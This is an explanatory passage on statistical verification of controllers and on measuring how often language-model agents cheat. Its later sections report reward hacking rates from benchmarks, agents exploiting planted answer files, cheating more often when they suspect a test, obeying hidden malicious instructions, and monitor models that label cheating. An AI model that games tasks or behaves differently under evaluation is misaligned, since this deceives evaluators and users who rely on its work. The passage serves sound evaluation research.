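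A statistical test can also be part of training. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a controller while enlarging the region of starting states from which it passes the test. Their controllers have no memory, but the test uses only complete runs, so it would work the same way for a recurrent network.

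The program begins with a small region in which a simple linear controller is provably safe under an approximate model of the plant. It trains a neural network on sample runs from that region, then tests it on new runs with random starting states and disturbances. If a run breaks a safety limit or scores too low, the program adds it to the training set and trains the network further. If the network passes, the program stretches the region along one axis and repeats the process. It stops stretching the region along an axis when it can't find a network that passes.

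The test has to show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs fail, which takes 459 runs without a failure. The program restarts the test after any retraining, because runs that helped to shape a controller are no longer independent evidence about it.

Repeated testing increases the chance of passing a controller that is worse than the limit. If each test has a 1% chance of making this error, the chance that at least one of 50 tests does so can reach 39%. An engineer who wants 99% confidence in the whole procedure could limit the chance of error in each test to 0.02%. That less than doubles the number of runs per test, from 459 to 848.

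The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the initial ones for a pole on a cart, and 224.04 times as large for a simulated quadrotor. If these factors refer to volume, which the method aims to maximize, both correspond to stretching each axis by about 57% on average, and the quadrotor's factor is larger because its state has 12 numbers while the cart's has four.

Curcio and colleagues also trained controllers with four versions of a standard reinforcement learning method. In the enlarged quadrotor region, these controllers broke the safety limits in 15% to 54% of runs, although their average scores had levelled off at similar values during training.

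The number of dimensions also affects what the test covers. In 12 dimensions, the inner half of the region along each axis contains only 1/4,096 of its volume. A controller that failed from every starting state in this inner part and no others would have an overall failure rate of 0.02% and an 89% chance of passing the test. This is less of a concern because runs that start further out normally pass through the center on their way to the target.

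On real hardware, with a large fan blowing at the quadrotor, the linear controller failed and the final neural controllers completed the course. The four controllers from the first training stage had passed the same statistical test on the small initial region, but three of them failed later trials. One could not stabilize the cart and pole, and two could not finish the quadrotor's course in a more detailed simulator.

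Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving a controller from simulation to reality. But the first-stage controllers had also had less training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the region's size from the effect of training. The failures do show how narrow the guarantee is. It covers a fixed number of steps in one simulator, with starting states and disturbances drawn from one distribution.

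### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has an even larger state. It works in steps, writing text and using tools, and each step can depend on the whole transcript of its instructions, earlier output and tool results. The transcript serves as the hidden state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are more possible transcripts of 31 pieces than hidden states in the drone controller of Eschmann and colleagues. Evaluators therefore run agents on sample tasks and count failures.

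One failure that testers count is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests for it in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

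More runs would make these rates more precise for the same 25 scenarios, but the sample size for conclusions about other situations would still be 25. Even if Gray Swan had drawn the scenarios at random from everything agents do and had measured each model's rate in every scenario perfectly, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of 27 percentage points at 95% confidence. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too wide to be due to chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% might not appear in another set of scenarios. A model that never cheated in these 25 scenarios might still cheat in up to 11% of others.

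In practice, test designers choose scenarios that offer a chance to cheat, so even these margins do not apply to ordinary work. Drawing any wider conclusion requires judging how closely that work resembles the test.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that how often agents cheat depends heavily on the type of task. It tested nine agents in ten categories, most of which included a planted opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one that did best in Gray Swan's test, never cheated in the drawing and software tasks, but it cheated in 25% of board games, 90% of mathematics problems and 100% of tedious calculations. Its overall score of 47% weights all ten categories equally, which few users would do.

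Small changes to the set-up also had large effects.

| Change | Agent | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence of a chess task reworded | GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| "Don't cheat!" added to every task | GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| "Don't cheat!" added to every task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% |
| General software for running agents instead of the developer's own | Muse Spark 1.3 | 41.6% | 96.6% |

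The original chess task asked the agent to beat the best chess programs, which it can't do by its own play. The new sentence asked it to show its chess ability with other players. Each version had only 20 runs, so the rates are rough. The 95% interval is 68% to 99% for the original wording and 3% to 38% for the new one. The intervals don't overlap, so the wording almost certainly made a difference. Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell from 30% to zero, but 20 runs without cheating are still consistent with a true rate of up to 14%.

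A measured failure rate applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and tasks. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

Planted tests also can't measure how often opportunities to cheat arise in ordinary work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends a cheating rate very close to zero because agents encounter these opportunities many times a day. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of opportunities and has 100 independent opportunities a day, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once that day. If only one task in 50 offers an opportunity, the same agent cheats in 0.016% of tasks.

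Failure counts are uncertain. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions and label any cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. If the model caught 80% of cases and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 8% would mean a true rate of 10%.

Unlike a simulated cart, an agent can also recognize a test. In CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs where they voiced suspicion that their honesty was being tested, and in 62.3% of the rest. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion, because an agent that finds a planted file has both a reason to suspect a test and an opportunity to cheat.

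Random sampling is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can achieve. Gray Swan tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. iAfrica reports that the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, obeyed them within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. A real attacker can keep trying after 15 attacks and reuse whatever works.

A failure rate doesn't measure harm. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could get worse even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

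A company can estimate how often cheating occurs in its own work by sampling that work directly. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen, independent transcripts and find no cheating, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of its transcripts contain cheating the reviewers would recognize. It would have to repeat the check after changing the model, the instructions or the tools.
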